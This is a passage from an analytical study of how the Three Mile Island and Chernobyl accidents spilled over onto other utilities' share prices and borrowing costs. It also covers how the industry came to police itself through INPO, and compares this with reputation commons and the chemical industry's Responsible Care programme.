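The accident could have caused a more lasting loss by raising the return that investors demanded. In standard finance theory, investors who hold shares in many companies can ignore a risk peculiar to one of them, because gains and losses elsewhere offset it. They still demand extra return for systematic risk, a share's tendency to fall along with the rest of the market, which beta measures. If a utility's beta rose from 0.35 to 0.45 and investors expected the market to earn 6 percentage points a year more than a safe bond, they would want another 0.6 points a year from that utility. On $1 billion of shares, that is $6 million a year for as long as the change lasts.

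Linke and Zumwalt argue that a reactor accident is unrelated to the state of the economy and so should not change beta, the measure of a stock's systematic risk. Their data support this, as do later figures from Chen and colleagues. In those figures, the nuclear group's beta went from 0.346 before the accident to 0.350 after it, and the non-nuclear group's went from 0.368 to 0.353. Bowen and colleagues, however, found a significant and lasting rise in systematic risk. *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors in the securities*, a thesis that used a model with fewer restrictive assumptions, also found a rise. The increase it found was largest and lasted longest at utilities that were operating reactors in 1979, but risk also rose at those that had only committed money to future plants.

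Farber (1991), in *Nuclear Power, Systematic Risk, And The Cost Of Capital*, found that adopting nuclear power had raised a utility's beta and its cost of equity even before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A study that compares nuclear and other utilities only after the accident would therefore overstate its effect, because investors already demanded a higher return from nuclear utilities.

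Total risk, meaning how much a share's return varies for any reason, rose across the industry after the accident, but this is weak evidence that the accident was the cause. In the 60 weeks after it, the standard deviation of weekly returns rose from 1.08 to 2.10 per cent for the nuclear group, and from 1.01 to 1.93 per cent for the utilities with no nuclear investment. Most of the increase must have come after October 1979, because the 1980 draft, whose data stop then, shows no change for the non-nuclear utilities and only a small, statistically insignificant rise for the nuclear ones. American interest rates were swinging violently in that later period, and because utilities borrow heavily, those swings would have affected them even without the accident.

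### Bondholders and insurers

Bond investors distinguished among utilities less finely than shareholders did. They lend for a fixed return, so they care mainly about whether the company can repay them. In May 1979 General Public Utilities cut its dividend and warned that it faced bankruptcy without government help, which made the danger of lending to a nuclear utility easy to see.

Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, measured the risk premium, the extra interest a borrower pays because it might default. Premiums rose after the accident for electric utilities in general, including those with no reactors, and rose more for those with reactors. Among utilities with reactors, the size of the increase did not depend on how much nuclear capacity they had.

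This is the best financial evidence that the loss spread across the industry regardless of what each company had done. If a utility's premium rose by a quarter of a percentage point, it paid an extra $250,000 a year on each $100 million of new bonds. The rise at companies with no reactors is harder to attribute to the accident, because lenders had other reasons to worry about utilities in 1979 and all of these bonds shared one event date. These problems affect the additional rise at nuclear companies less.

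*The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns* (Davidson and Thornton, 1985) found no significant loss to shareholders of the property and liability insurers in the American Nuclear Insurers pool, which had agreed to pay for accidents. The pool divided the claims among its members, and the claims were modest for companies of that size. Investors in 1979 thus marked down other nuclear utilities, which had no legal duty to pay for this accident, more than the insurers, which did.

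### Chernobyl and the dispute over nuclear share

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was of a design that no American utility used, so the accident could not have shown an American owner that its own valves or gauges were faulty. If the owner's shares fell anyway, it was probably because investors expected a collective backlash by regulators, customers or voters against the whole industry.

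Fields and Janjigian (1989), in *The effect of Chernobyl on electric-utility stock prices*, found that American utility shares had significant negative abnormal returns on average over the 20 days after Chernobyl. According to Ferstl and colleagues, utilities without reactors also lost value, but those with reactors lost more, and the risk of the shares did not change significantly.

Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1993) complicated this result. They sorted utilities into those with a large nuclear share, those with a smaller one and those with none. All three groups lost value, but the middle group lost the most. Aktar calls this an anomaly, because a company that relied more on nuclear power should have had more to fear. Aktar puts the middle group's nuclear share at up to 20 per cent, but Ferstl and colleagues put it at between 10 and 20 per cent.

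Aktar repeated the exercise with 99 utilities, measuring abnormal returns from 28 April, when the news reached American markets. (His text describes a window of three trading days, some of his tables one of four.) He gave separate groups to companies that were building nuclear plants and companies already in trouble with regulators:

| Utilities | Number | Average cumulative abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
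| No nuclear plants | 37 | −0.24% (not significant) |
| Less than 20% nuclear | 11 | −1.59% |
| 20% to 40% nuclear | 13 | −1.91% |
| More than 40% nuclear | 6 | −2.64% |
| Building nuclear plants | 27 | −4.50% |
| In trouble with regulators | 17 | −5.59% |
| All | 99 | −2.12% |

The first four groups contain only 67 companies, so the other 32 must belong only to the last two groups, and some belong to both. Across the first four groups, losses rise steadily with nuclear share. The increases are small, and Aktar acknowledges that they aren't statistically significant in a simple comparison of group averages. But his regression, which uses 95 of the companies and accounts for construction and regulatory trouble, finds a significant effect of about 0.4 percentage points for every additional 10 points of nuclear share.

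This probably explains the odd result in Kalra and colleagues. Public Service Company of New Hampshire was only 10 per cent nuclear in 1986, so sorting utilities by current nuclear share would have put it in the middle group. But it had spent over $1.3 billion on its part of the unfinished Seabrook plant, and its shares fell 7.5 per cent. United Illuminating of Connecticut, which was 8 per cent nuclear and also deeply committed to Seabrook, was among the companies hit hardest. A few such utilities could have pulled down the result for the middle group.

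The studies are broadly consistent. Utilities with reactors lost more than utilities without them, and among the owners, those with a larger nuclear share lost somewhat more. Whether a company was still building a reactor mattered more than how much power it got from finished ones.

Few investors seem to have expected utilities without nuclear plants to gain from their nuclear rivals' trouble. The 37 non-nuclear utilities lost slightly as a group, although a dozen had positive abnormal returns and UtiliCorp United gained 3.55 per cent. Aktar also checked whether companies with spare generating capacity did better, as they would have if investors had expected them to sell power to nuclear neighbours at high prices, but found no significant effect.

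### What a good record was worth

Aktar ran the same regression for both accidents, and the results are much alike although seven years and an ocean separated the two events. Each figure below is an additional loss in percentage points, with the other factors held constant:

| | Three Mile Island, 88 utilities | Chernobyl, 95 utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional 10 points of nuclear share | 0.5 | 0.4 |
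| Nuclear plant under construction | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Already in trouble with regulators | 2.6 | 2.4 |

After Chernobyl, a utility that was 40 per cent nuclear, was building a plant and was in trouble with regulators could expect to lose about 6 per cent. Nuclear share accounted for 1.6 percentage points of this, construction for 2.0 and regulatory trouble for 2.4. A utility with the same nuclear share but no construction or regulatory trouble could expect to lose about 1.6 per cent.

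Investors evidently told utilities apart, so their fates were only partly shared. An owner could reduce its losses from another company's accident by putting its own affairs in order, without inspecting anyone else, which weakens the case for policing. Suppose a utility with shares worth $1 billion is 40 per cent nuclear and in trouble with regulators but is building nothing. Another company's accident would cost its shareholders 4 per cent, or $40 million. If the utility cleared its record with regulators, the loss would be only $16 million. If such an accident has a one-in-ten chance over the next decade, clearing its record saves $2.4 million on average. Helping to fund a common inspectorate that halves the chance of an accident saves $2 million on average, and the utility would save that even if only the others paid. Once it has cleared its record, the inspectorate is worth only $800,000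 to it.

The regulatory effect reflects more than safety, however. Aktar's group includes companies in dispute with the NRC and others waiting for a state commission to decide whether customers would pay for a plant. Investors may have marked down the second group because an alarmed commission was now more likely to refuse, however well the company ran its reactors. Better operator training would not have settled the evacuation dispute that was holding up Seabrook. Good standing with regulators protected a utility, and careful operation was only one way to get it.

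Aktar also tested whether investors worried more about reactors near large populations, a risk that owners could not reduce by moving their plants. In the Three Mile Island data, each additional 100,000 people living within ten miles of a company's plants was associated with a further loss of about 0.7 percentage points. This is significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in ten. Because the companies share an event date, even that may overstate the strength of the evidence. He also had to use population figures from after 1990 for both accidents. He found no effect for Chernobyl, although the United States was then debating whether to shrink the evacuation zone around plants from ten miles to five. His abstract reports larger losses near cities without limiting the finding to Three Mile Island.

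### What share prices leave out

Share prices reflect only the losses that investors expect shareholders to bear. The shareholders of the hypothetical utility with one idle reactor lost only $4.6 million, because customers paid most of the cost. If the company's shares had been worth $500 million, an event study would have shown a fall of less than 1 per cent, and a reader might have concluded that Three Mile Island hardly affected the company. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* notes that taxpayers also bore part of the loss when utilities cancelled plants.

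An event study also measures only how investors react to new information. By March 1979 utilities had stopped ordering reactors and investors already charged nuclear companies more for capital, so share prices reflected part of the industry's decline before the accident. The largest losses came years later, on plants such as Shoreham, and nobody in April 1979 could have known which plants would incur them. A five-week window measures the average loss investors feared, which may have been too high for most companies and was certainly too low for a few.

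A fall in a utility's share price also does not prove that another company harmed it. When the owner of a Babcock & Wilcox reactor lost value in 1979, investors may have been reacting to new rules they expected because of the accident. They may also have been learning that the owner's reactor had been dangerous all along. Better policing of General Public Utilities would have prevented any loss due to new rules, but only work on the owner's own plant would have removed the danger there. Chernobyl is clearer evidence that one operator's accident can harm others, because the Soviet reactor revealed so little about American ones.

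Government-owned utilities, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority and Sacramento's municipal utility, had no shares, so these studies of share prices could not include them.

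## How the utilities came to inspect one another, 1979 to 1989

The heads of the other utilities acted while those losses were still forecasts. In April 1979, within weeks of the accident, eight of them formed a committee to direct the industry's response. One member, John Selby of Consumers Power in Michigan, said in a speech that autumn, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, that "the nuclear option was on trial, probably for its life". His company was then building two Babcock & Wilcox reactors at Midland, which it abandoned in 1984 after spending about $4 billion.

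### The decision of 1979

The committee asked the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research body, to investigate the accident independently. According to Selby, its engineers found about two dozen contributing factors, and the core would have survived if almost any one of them had been a little different. A second committee, under the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, looked at how utilities chose, trained and assessed the people who ran their plants. It recommended a common institute to improve plant operation. On 28 June, three months after the accident, four industry associations announced plans for one.

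The best-known call for such a body came four months later, at the end of October, from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission, appointed by President Carter and chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, told the industry that it must "set and police its own standards of excellence". The commissioners reasoned that a company could meet every government requirement and still run an unsafe plant. They wanted standards for management, quality assurance and operating procedures, and independent evaluations to check that plants met them. They also wanted someone to collect operating experience from every plant and pass on the lessons quickly, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

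The commissioners called INPO "recently created" and suggested it for the job, so they were endorsing a decision the executives had already made. The inquiry may still have influenced that decision, since the executives had known about it since April. The inquiry also made INPO harder to abandon, because after October a utility that refused to join would have had to explain itself to Congress.

Congress was impatient. The Senate had already voted for a limited ban on construction when two congressional subcommittees questioned Kemeny on 31 October, at a joint hearing recorded in *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (U.S. Congress, 1980). Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear power, said he had once hoped that plants would be safe "because all parties involved had an interest" in preventing accidents. Since the accident he had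 moved from opposing a moratorium on new construction permits to leaning towards one, at least until the companies and their regulators got "their houses in order". He evidently no longer believed that a common interest in safety would be enough if each owner acted on it alone.

Roger Mattson, who led the NRC's own study of the accident's lessons, met the organisers in August. Mattson (1979), in *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, noted that they had yet to convince 250 utility chief executives that INPO would be useful, and that they planned regional meetings to do so by early September. Only about forty utilities operated reactors, so most of the 250 must have run companies that were still building a reactor, owned a share in one or had none at all.

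The organisers could also offer utilities a financial reason to join INPO. Financial specialists were working on a mutual insurance plan for the extraordinary costs of a future accident, and Mattson and Selby reported that utilities would probably have to join INPO to take part. Selby expected this requirement to bring in the whole industry even though membership was voluntary. In 1980 utilities founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covered the cost of replacement power when an accident put a member's reactor out of service.

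Three months of replacement power cost the hypothetical utility with one idle reactor $22.5 million, so a full year would have cost about $90 million. INPO planned to spend $11 million a year, or roughly $157,000 for each of seventy reactors. A utility that stayed out to free ride would have saved that sum but had no insurance against a cost more than 500 times as large. However, the condition applied only to membership, so a utility could pay its dues, let the inspectors in and change nothing.

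### The plan for INPO

A 1979 industry brochure, *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, set out a plan for INPO to have about 200 staff. Fifty would evaluate plants and help utilities act on the findings, and eighty would work on training and standards for good operation. The rest would keep lists of experts and equipment for emergencies or run the organisation.

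Six teams of five would visit the plants, probably once a year. They would look at management, operating practices, training, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency plans, then discuss the results with the utility and give it a report. Most team members would be INPO employees, but member utilities could lend staff, which made INPO's evaluations a form of peer review from the start.

Only a quarter of the staff would inspect plants, at a cost of about $2.75 million a year. Even if there were one very costly accident a century, a pessimistic assumption, the owners would together have paid an average of only $3.5 million a year in retrospective premiums. The inspections would have had to prevent almost four in five of these accidents to save the owners more in premiums than the inspections cost. The executives can hardly have expected that, so they must have had larger losses in mind,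 as Selby's speech suggests.

Under this plan INPO would inspect utilities and advise them, but this fell short of policing because INPO could not make them take the advice. The brochure listed no penalties, and according to it, INPO's philosophy was to "help the utilities to help themselves rather than preempt their management responsibilities". The executives may have been unwilling to give a new body power over their own companies, or they may have left out enforcement because they still had 250 colleagues to persuade.

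The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 and based it in Atlanta. Its first president was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that the founders at first wanted directors from outside the industry, to make INPO independent. They chose chief executives of nuclear utilities instead, because utilities might not have accepted the authority of an outside board. Pressure on a badly run company would therefore have to come from its fellow members, some of whom might later face the same pressure themselves.

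### The first evaluations and the closed meetings

INPO began evaluating plants in 1980. According to Taylor and Wolak, it had carried out more than 1,200 evaluations by 2010, more than sixteen at every plant. That averages about one every two years, half as often as the planners had intended.

At first INPO sent its report on each plant to the whole industry, hoping to shame the poor performers. Joseph Rees read dozens of these reports for his history of INPO and found them so tactful that they were evasive. In a passage that Taylor and Wolak quote, he concluded that INPO's officials "were pulling their punches" because the chief executives were nervous about what blunt reports might lead to.

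The utilities had reason to fear leaks. A state commission could have used a frank report to refuse a rate increase, and opponents of the plant could have used it in a licensing hearing. After Three Mile Island, investors had also marked down utilities in trouble with regulators by an extra 2.6 percentage points. Owners wanted their neighbours' faults corrected, but in the early 1980s they seem to have cared more about keeping their own quiet.

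INPO then stopped circulating the reports and sent each one only to the company that owned the plant, including its chief executive. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, said this led to more open discussion of problems. He had an interest in defending confidentiality, but the early reports were bland, which supports his claim.

INPO's reports were private, so it used a closed annual meeting of the chief executives to shame poor performers in front of other companies. Zack Pate, INPO's president from 1984, showed them each utility's name and latest rating, from one for the best to five for the worst. The best received praise and a plaque, and Pate discussed the problems of the worst in front of everyone. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the list "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and he called the method "management by embarrassment".

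Taylor and Wolak consider this embarrassment very effective. Their evidence is mostly the executive's description, which shows that a poor rating hurt but not how often it led a utility to improve. Embarrassment had little effect on Philadelphia Electric for years, though.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Taylor and Wolak, drawing on Rees, recount that INPO's evaluators found that managers there were unwilling to enforce standards and that the head office gave little support for change. A year later the evaluators again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but the next evaluation found many faults. INPO finally assembled a panel from across the industry, which harshly criticised the senior managers. The company's board eased them into early retirement, and their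 successors made the changes INPO wanted.

Observers often cite this as the first time INPO forced a utility to follow its recommendations. Taylor and Wolak's account leaves out the federal government's actions at the time. The Los Angeles Times, in *Critics, Supporters of Nuclear Power See It Nearing a Point*, reports that the government shut Peach Bottom in March 1987 because control room workers had been sleeping on the job. The senior managers left in 1988, and the NRC did not let the plant restart until 1989.

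By the time the managers left, the board had been paying for replacement power for about a year and needed the NRC's permission to reopen. The panel's criticism gave the board strong reason to think the NRC would not give permission while the same people were in charge. Without the federal order, the board might have ignored the panel, as the managers had ignored the earlier evaluations. Still, INPO seems to have done something the NRC could not easily have done alone, because its panel could judge the company's leaders as fellow executives, while a regulator mostly dealt with breaches of its rules.

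The case suggests that understanding the common danger is not enough to make a company behave. Lee Everett of Philadelphia Electric was one of the eight executives who led the industry's response in 1979. He helped create INPO because a badly run plant threatened every owner, yet he was chairman of Philadelphia Electric when the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

Critics of the NRC thought it relied too much on INPO. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, quotes an unnamed NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". But the NRC had not given up its own powers, since it closed Peach Bottom that same year.

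### Rees's argument

Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, supplied the phrase that Rees used as his title. In a speech to the heads of other nuclear utilities, he told them that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". By licensee he meant a company with an NRC licence to run a reactor. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of each other*, built an explanation of INPO on this idea, and in outline it runs as follows:

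1. A serious accident at one nuclear plant would harm every company that owned one, and might end the industry.
2. An owner could not remove this danger by running its own plant well, because the accident might happen at someone else's.
3. After Three Mile Island, the utilities' chief executives understood this.
4. Federal rules set only minimum requirements, so a company could obey them all and still have an accident.
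5. The nuclear utilities were a small group whose leaders knew one another and cared what the others thought, so they could put pressure on a badly run company.

The executives therefore had good reason to agree on standards higher than the NRC's and to hold one another to them. Rees concluded that they largely succeeded through INPO.

He called the result communitarian regulation, meaning that an industry develops a shared view of how its members ought to behave, and the members collectively put enough pressure on one another to make that behaviour routine. Two chapters of his book, "Industrial Morality" and "Communal Pressure", are named after these two parts. The NRC might require a utility to train its operators for a certain number of hours and fine it for falling short. Under communitarian regulation, INPO would also ask whether managers noticed when an operator ignored a procedure,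 and a company that did badly would have to face its peers at the annual meeting.

Rees based the book on INPO's evaluation reports and well over a hundred interviews with people in the industry and at INPO. The interviews are good evidence for the third and fifth premises, which concern what executives believed and how they treated one another. For example, only someone who attended Pate's presentation could have told an outsider what it was like.

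Rees's interviews with executives are weaker evidence that shared fate caused the utilities to police one another, or that the policing made plants safer. The executives spoke years after the accident, when they knew that INPO had survived and had reason to be proud of it. A manager may also sincerely say that he corrected a fault out of duty to the industry, even if he would have left it alone without the NRC watching.

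The first two premises are about losses, and the share prices of 1979 and 1986 only partly support them. The losses were several per cent, and smaller for owners in good standing with regulators. Owners with half-built reactors had far more to fear than the rest, although McCarthy's phrase suggests that all were in equal danger. The premises are more convincing as a description of the worst case. Taylor and Wolak point out that a country can produce electricity without reactors, so a government could close every nuclear plant after an accident. Share prices in 1979 gave little sign that investors expected this, but an executive planning for the next accident could reasonably have feared it.

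The safety record does not settle the question either. Taylor and Wolak cite research by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, who found that unplanned shutdowns became less frequent after Three Mile Island, and that plants with the worst earlier records improved most. INPO's pressure on weak performers could explain that pattern, but so could the NRC's Action Plan, which took effect in the same years. Plants also tend to improve after an unusually bad run, whether or not anyone intervenes.

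In federal statistics, however, the industry's capacity factor (the share of its maximum possible output that it produces) hardly moved for most of the 1980s. It was about 56 per cent in 1980 and 57 per cent in 1987, and it began to climb only at the end of the decade, although Taylor and Wolak describe a steady rise. The measure is imperfect, because a utility that shuts a reactor to install safety equipment lowers its capacity factor. But if INPO had transformed how utilities ran their plants by the mid-1980s, output would probably have risen sooner.

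### Why INPO's power came later than its founding

The founding of INPO fits the idea of shared fate well. The executives had long known about the danger, but it took the accident at Three Mile Island to make them act. They formed their committee within weeks and announced the institute within three months, before the presidential commission had reported and before most of the losses had occurred.

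Shared fate explains INPO's power less well. The danger was at least as plain in 1979 as in 1987, yet INPO spent its first years writing tactful reports and took about eight years to win its first famous confrontation. If the danger alone had been enough to make owners discipline one another, they could have done it in 1981.

At Peach Bottom, INPO's inspectors knew what was wrong and reported it repeatedly, but could not get the company to act. They gained influence over its managers only once the NRC had closed the plant and the rest of the industry joined in. A defender of Rees could attribute INPO's slow start to the time any new organisation needs to hire inspectors, train them and learn what a good plant looks like, but that would not explain the company's failure to act on their reports.

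Other explanations may account for more of this later growth. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes the industry's reforms to a wish to avoid harsher government action. Some accounts stress insurance, because a poor INPO rating could raise an owner's premiums, though the 1979 plan concerned only membership. Members also valued INPO's services, such as its analysis of mishaps at other plants, described in *Overview of INPO and its programs*. Many managers, like Wilkinson, had served in the navy's nuclear programme and were used to strict inspection by people whose judgement they respected.

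Fear of regulation is hard to separate from shared fate, because new rules were one of the main ways an accident at one company harmed the others. But an owner that feared Congress more than another accident needed INPO to look convincing, and might be content with polite reports even if INPO did little to find and correct faults. The early evaluations suggest that many members were satisfied with an institute that only looked convincing, at least for a few years.

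INPO's services and the insurance requirement could both have strengthened it gradually. A utility that relied on INPO's training and warnings, and needed membership to stay insured, had more to lose by defying it in 1987 than in 1980. It also took several rounds of ratings before a chief executive at Pate's closed meetings could see that his company was always near the bottom. An executive may be embarrassed to come last in any industry, whether or not its companies share a fate, but the shared danger gave everyone else in the room a reason to care who was last.

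### The lawsuit that ended in 1983

Owners who share a fate can reduce their losses by making one another's plants safer or, at much lower cost, by limiting what outsiders learn about those plants. The lawsuit between the owner of Three Mile Island and the maker of its reactor may be an example of the second approach.

General Public Utilities sued Babcock & Wilcox in March 1980, blaming it for the accident. The utility's strongest evidence was the Davis-Besse event, after which Babcock & Wilcox had failed to pass its engineers' warnings on to customers. Babcock & Wilcox answered that the utility's operators had caused the accident by shutting off pumps that would have kept the core covered. The trial opened in New York in November 1982. Other reactor owners could not welcome either argument, because the court would either find fault with a company that had supplied seven other working reactors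 or find, in effect, that an American utility could not be trusted to run one.

The two companies settled in January 1983, before the judge had ruled. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983), Babcock & Wilcox agreed to give General Public Utilities up to $37 million in rebates on equipment and services over ten years. The utility would receive the rebates only if it kept buying from the company it had accused of causing the accident. It said it would spend the money on the $1 billion clean-up. The Monitor puts the claim at $4 billion, which would make the maximum rebate less than 1 per cent of the claim. *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, by Three Mile Island Alert, a local group opposed to the plant, gives the amount first claimed as $500 million, which would make the maximum rebate about 7 per cent.

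Other reactor owners had reason to want the trial to end, since more weeks of testimony about faulty instructions and poorly trained operators could have hurt them all. If any of them pressed for a settlement, they were trying to end a public examination of the causes of an accident they had no part in, out of the same fear that led them to found INPO.

The Monitor mentions no such pressure, and the small settlement does not prove it. Both sides had made serious mistakes, so General Public Utilities might well have lost the case or won little. Owners of other Babcock & Wilcox reactors relied on the manufacturer for parts and engineering help, and a judgment near $4 billion could have ruined the company. They could have urged a settlement to keep their supplier in business, even if they cared little about the publicity.

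The settlement also came too late to hide much. Witnesses had been testifying in open court for almost three months. NRC staff went through the trial record for safety information the agency had missed, and completed the NRC's *Report of the Review of the Babcock and Wilcox General Public Utilities* (1983) in March, two months after the companies settled.

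## When a shared loss leads firms to police one another, and when it does not

Reactor owners in 1979 could lose a great deal from a neighbour's accident and could gain almost no customers from it. Companies in most other industries compete, so an accident at one may send business to the rest. A firm's stake in a rival's accident is its spillover loss minus its rivalry gain, and policing is worth that stake multiplied by the fall in the chance of an accident:

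V = (L − G) × (p₀ − p₁)

V is the yearly value of policing to one firm, L is its spillover loss, and G is its rivalry gain. The yearly chance of an accident is p₀ without policing and p₁ with it.

### The policing calculation

Suppose one of an industry's ten firms is careless and has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. Inspecting it and pressing it to improve would cost $20 million a year and cut the risk to 1 per cent. If the accident happens, each of the other nine firms loses $500 million and gains no customers. Policing therefore saves each an average of $5 million a year, or $45 million for all nine. They should pay for it jointly, but none would do so alone, because it would spend $20 million to save $5 million.

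If the nine split the bill equally, each pays $2.2 million and comes out $2.8 million ahead. A firm that withholds its share still saves the full $5 million, while the other eight pay $2.5 million each. If four firms withhold their shares, the remaining five pay $4 million each and still come out $1 million ahead. If one more drops out, the last four only break even and may give up. A firm that thinks the others are close to giving up therefore has a reason to keep paying, because withholding its $4 million would put its $5 million saving at risk.

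Competition weakens the case for policing quickly:

| Rivalry gain per firm | Stake per firm | Yearly value of policing per firm | Value to all nine | Value to all nine after the $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $5 million | $45 million | $25 million |
| $400 million | $100 million | $1 million | $9 million | −$11 million |
| $600 million | −$100 million | −$1 million | −$9 million | −$29 million |

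At a rivalry gain of $600 million, each competitor profits from the accident and would be worse off preventing it, even if the inspections were free. But policing costs a competitor more than it saves once the rivalry gain passes about $278 million. Between $278 million and $500 million, an accident hurts every firm in the industry, yet the firms have no financial reason to prevent it. An executive in such an industry could sincerely say that all the companies would suffer together and still do nothing about the careless one.

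One company's failure can hurt its rivals even when they compete for the same customers. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study of American drug recalls in which one company's recall lowered the combined share price of fifty rivals by 1 per cent. Share prices reflect both gains and losses, because investors weigh the customers a rival might win against the sales and freedom it might lose. In this case they evidently expected the losses to be larger.

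Brewers have experienced both effects. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes research which found that when one American state prohibited alcohol, breweries multiplied in the neighbouring states. When many neighbouring states did so, the number of local breweries fell, because prohibition had begun to threaten the legitimacy of brewing itself.

The calculation leaves out what the careless firm itself would lose. If an accident would cost it more than $2 billion, cutting the annual risk by one percentage point is worth more than $20 million a year to it, and it should pay for the improvements without pressure. It may not do so because its managers underestimate the danger, in which case inspectors can help by showing them what is wrong. Or the damage may exceed everything the firm owns, so its shareholders would bear only part of the loss. Information won't change that firm's behaviour, and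 its rivals would have to penalise it for carelessness.

A firm's reason to police others depends as much on how far policing lowers the risk as on how much the firm stands to lose. INPO reported serious faults at Peach Bottom for years, but the plant's managers changed little. INPO's evaluations can't have lowered the chance of an accident there by much, however large a loss the other owners feared.

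### Cheaper ways to limit the loss

Firms can also reduce what an accident would cost them without reducing the risk of one. The careless firm's 2 per cent risk costs each of its nine rivals an average of $10 million a year. Policing halves the chance of an accident and saves each rival $5 million a year. A joint publicity campaign that halved the spillover loss, to $250 million, would save each rival the same amount. The rivals would prefer the campaign if it cost less than $20 million a year, but people who live near the careless firm's plant would not, because the chance of an accident would still be 2 per cent.

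The campaign would also weaken the case for policing later. With only $250 million to lose, each firm would value policing at $2.5 million a year. The nine together would value it at $22.5 million, barely more than it costs. If one withheld its share, the other eight would only break even.

A firm can also act alone, by persuading regulators and customers that it differs from the careless one. Suppose this would cut its own spillover loss from $500 million to $100 million. It would save $8 million a year and keep the whole benefit, so free riding would not arise. If all nine firms did this, policing would be worth only $9 million to them in total, and the careless firm's risk would remain at 2 per cent.

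### The reputation commons

Whether a firm can separate itself from the others depends on what outsiders can see. When outsiders cannot tell an industry's careful firms from its careless ones, all of them end up with one joint reputation, which King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called a "reputation commons". The term comes from the study of fisheries and pastures, where each user has an incentive to take too much. A reputation cannot be used up in this way, but one firm can damage it for all. Barnett and King give the example of contaminated spinach, which hurt sales of all salad products, including those of companies whose spinach was clean, because shoppers could not judge each company separately.

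Governments sometimes punish a whole industry for other reasons. A single rule is easier to administer than a separate one for each company, and American water pollution rules often set one guideline for an entire industry. When the US government could not determine which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. A company with an excellent reputation still had to pay, much as a utility with well-trained operators still had to install the equipment in the NRC's Action Plan.

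A shared reputation can also make each firm less careful about its own conduct. *Reputation for Privacy* models companies tempted to sell their customers' data. A sufficiently patient monopoly refrains, because customers who detect a sale will punish it for a long time. When there are several companies and customers do not know which of them sold the data, the punishment is only temporary, and fear for their reputation may no longer stop the companies from selling.

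A shared reputation is hardest to repair when outsiders judge an industry by its worst member. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (2014) analyses reputation this way in the case of European chlorine makers, which tried to recover from accusations that they were unsafe. In such an industry, nine careful firms could each spend heavily on their own plants without improving their joint reputation, because a careless tenth firm would still determine it.

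Careful firms can try to raise the standard of the whole industry, or they can help outsiders tell them apart from careless ones. *Managing Industry Reputation* (Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma, 2008) describes a tension between these strategies in two industries under public attack, where companies wanted to defend a common reputation while still competing individually.

Firms that want to distinguish themselves from others in their industry often form a club that certifies its members. Barnett and King list the conditions such a certificate must meet before outsiders should believe it. Membership must be worthwhile for careful firms but not for careless ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check that members comply. Customers or regulators must also be able to reward and punish individual companies, since a certificate doesn't protect members from a rule that applies to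 the whole industry.

A club that meets all these conditions protects its members but shuts out the firm most likely to have an accident. The members have no right to inspect that firm, and its risk falls only if exclusion hurts it enough to make it improve. Exclusion can hurt badly in banking, where firms depend on dealing with one another. *Banks' Reputation Commons*, a study of the New York Clearing House, an association of banks, finds that self-regulation can protect a shared reputation if the association has effective sanctions and can exclude firms.

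### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On 3 December 1984 a toxic gas, methyl isocyanate, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical executives responded in much the same language as nuclear executives had in 1979. Dave Buzelli, a vice-president of Dow Chemical, recalled realising that however well his company performed, "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, called Bhopal "an industry issue", though he had an obvious motive for spreading the blame. Better evidence of a shared loss came from an insurance broker, who complained that underwriters had become ready to refuse any chemical-related business, even if it posed no hazard to the public.

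Polls suggest that the public also blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 per cent. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies and the industry.

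In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association had begun some of the work soon after Bhopal, but the full programme took nearly five years, whereas the utilities founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island. Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than a hundred management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, how customers handled products, and relations with people living near the plants.

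Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust or regard as unsafe. That fits the idea of a reputation commons, but an industry that only wanted to look better would also adopt a code.

Responsible Care specified which activities companies had to carry out, but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify how large. King and Lenox point out that a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled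 a member for failing to meet the requirements.

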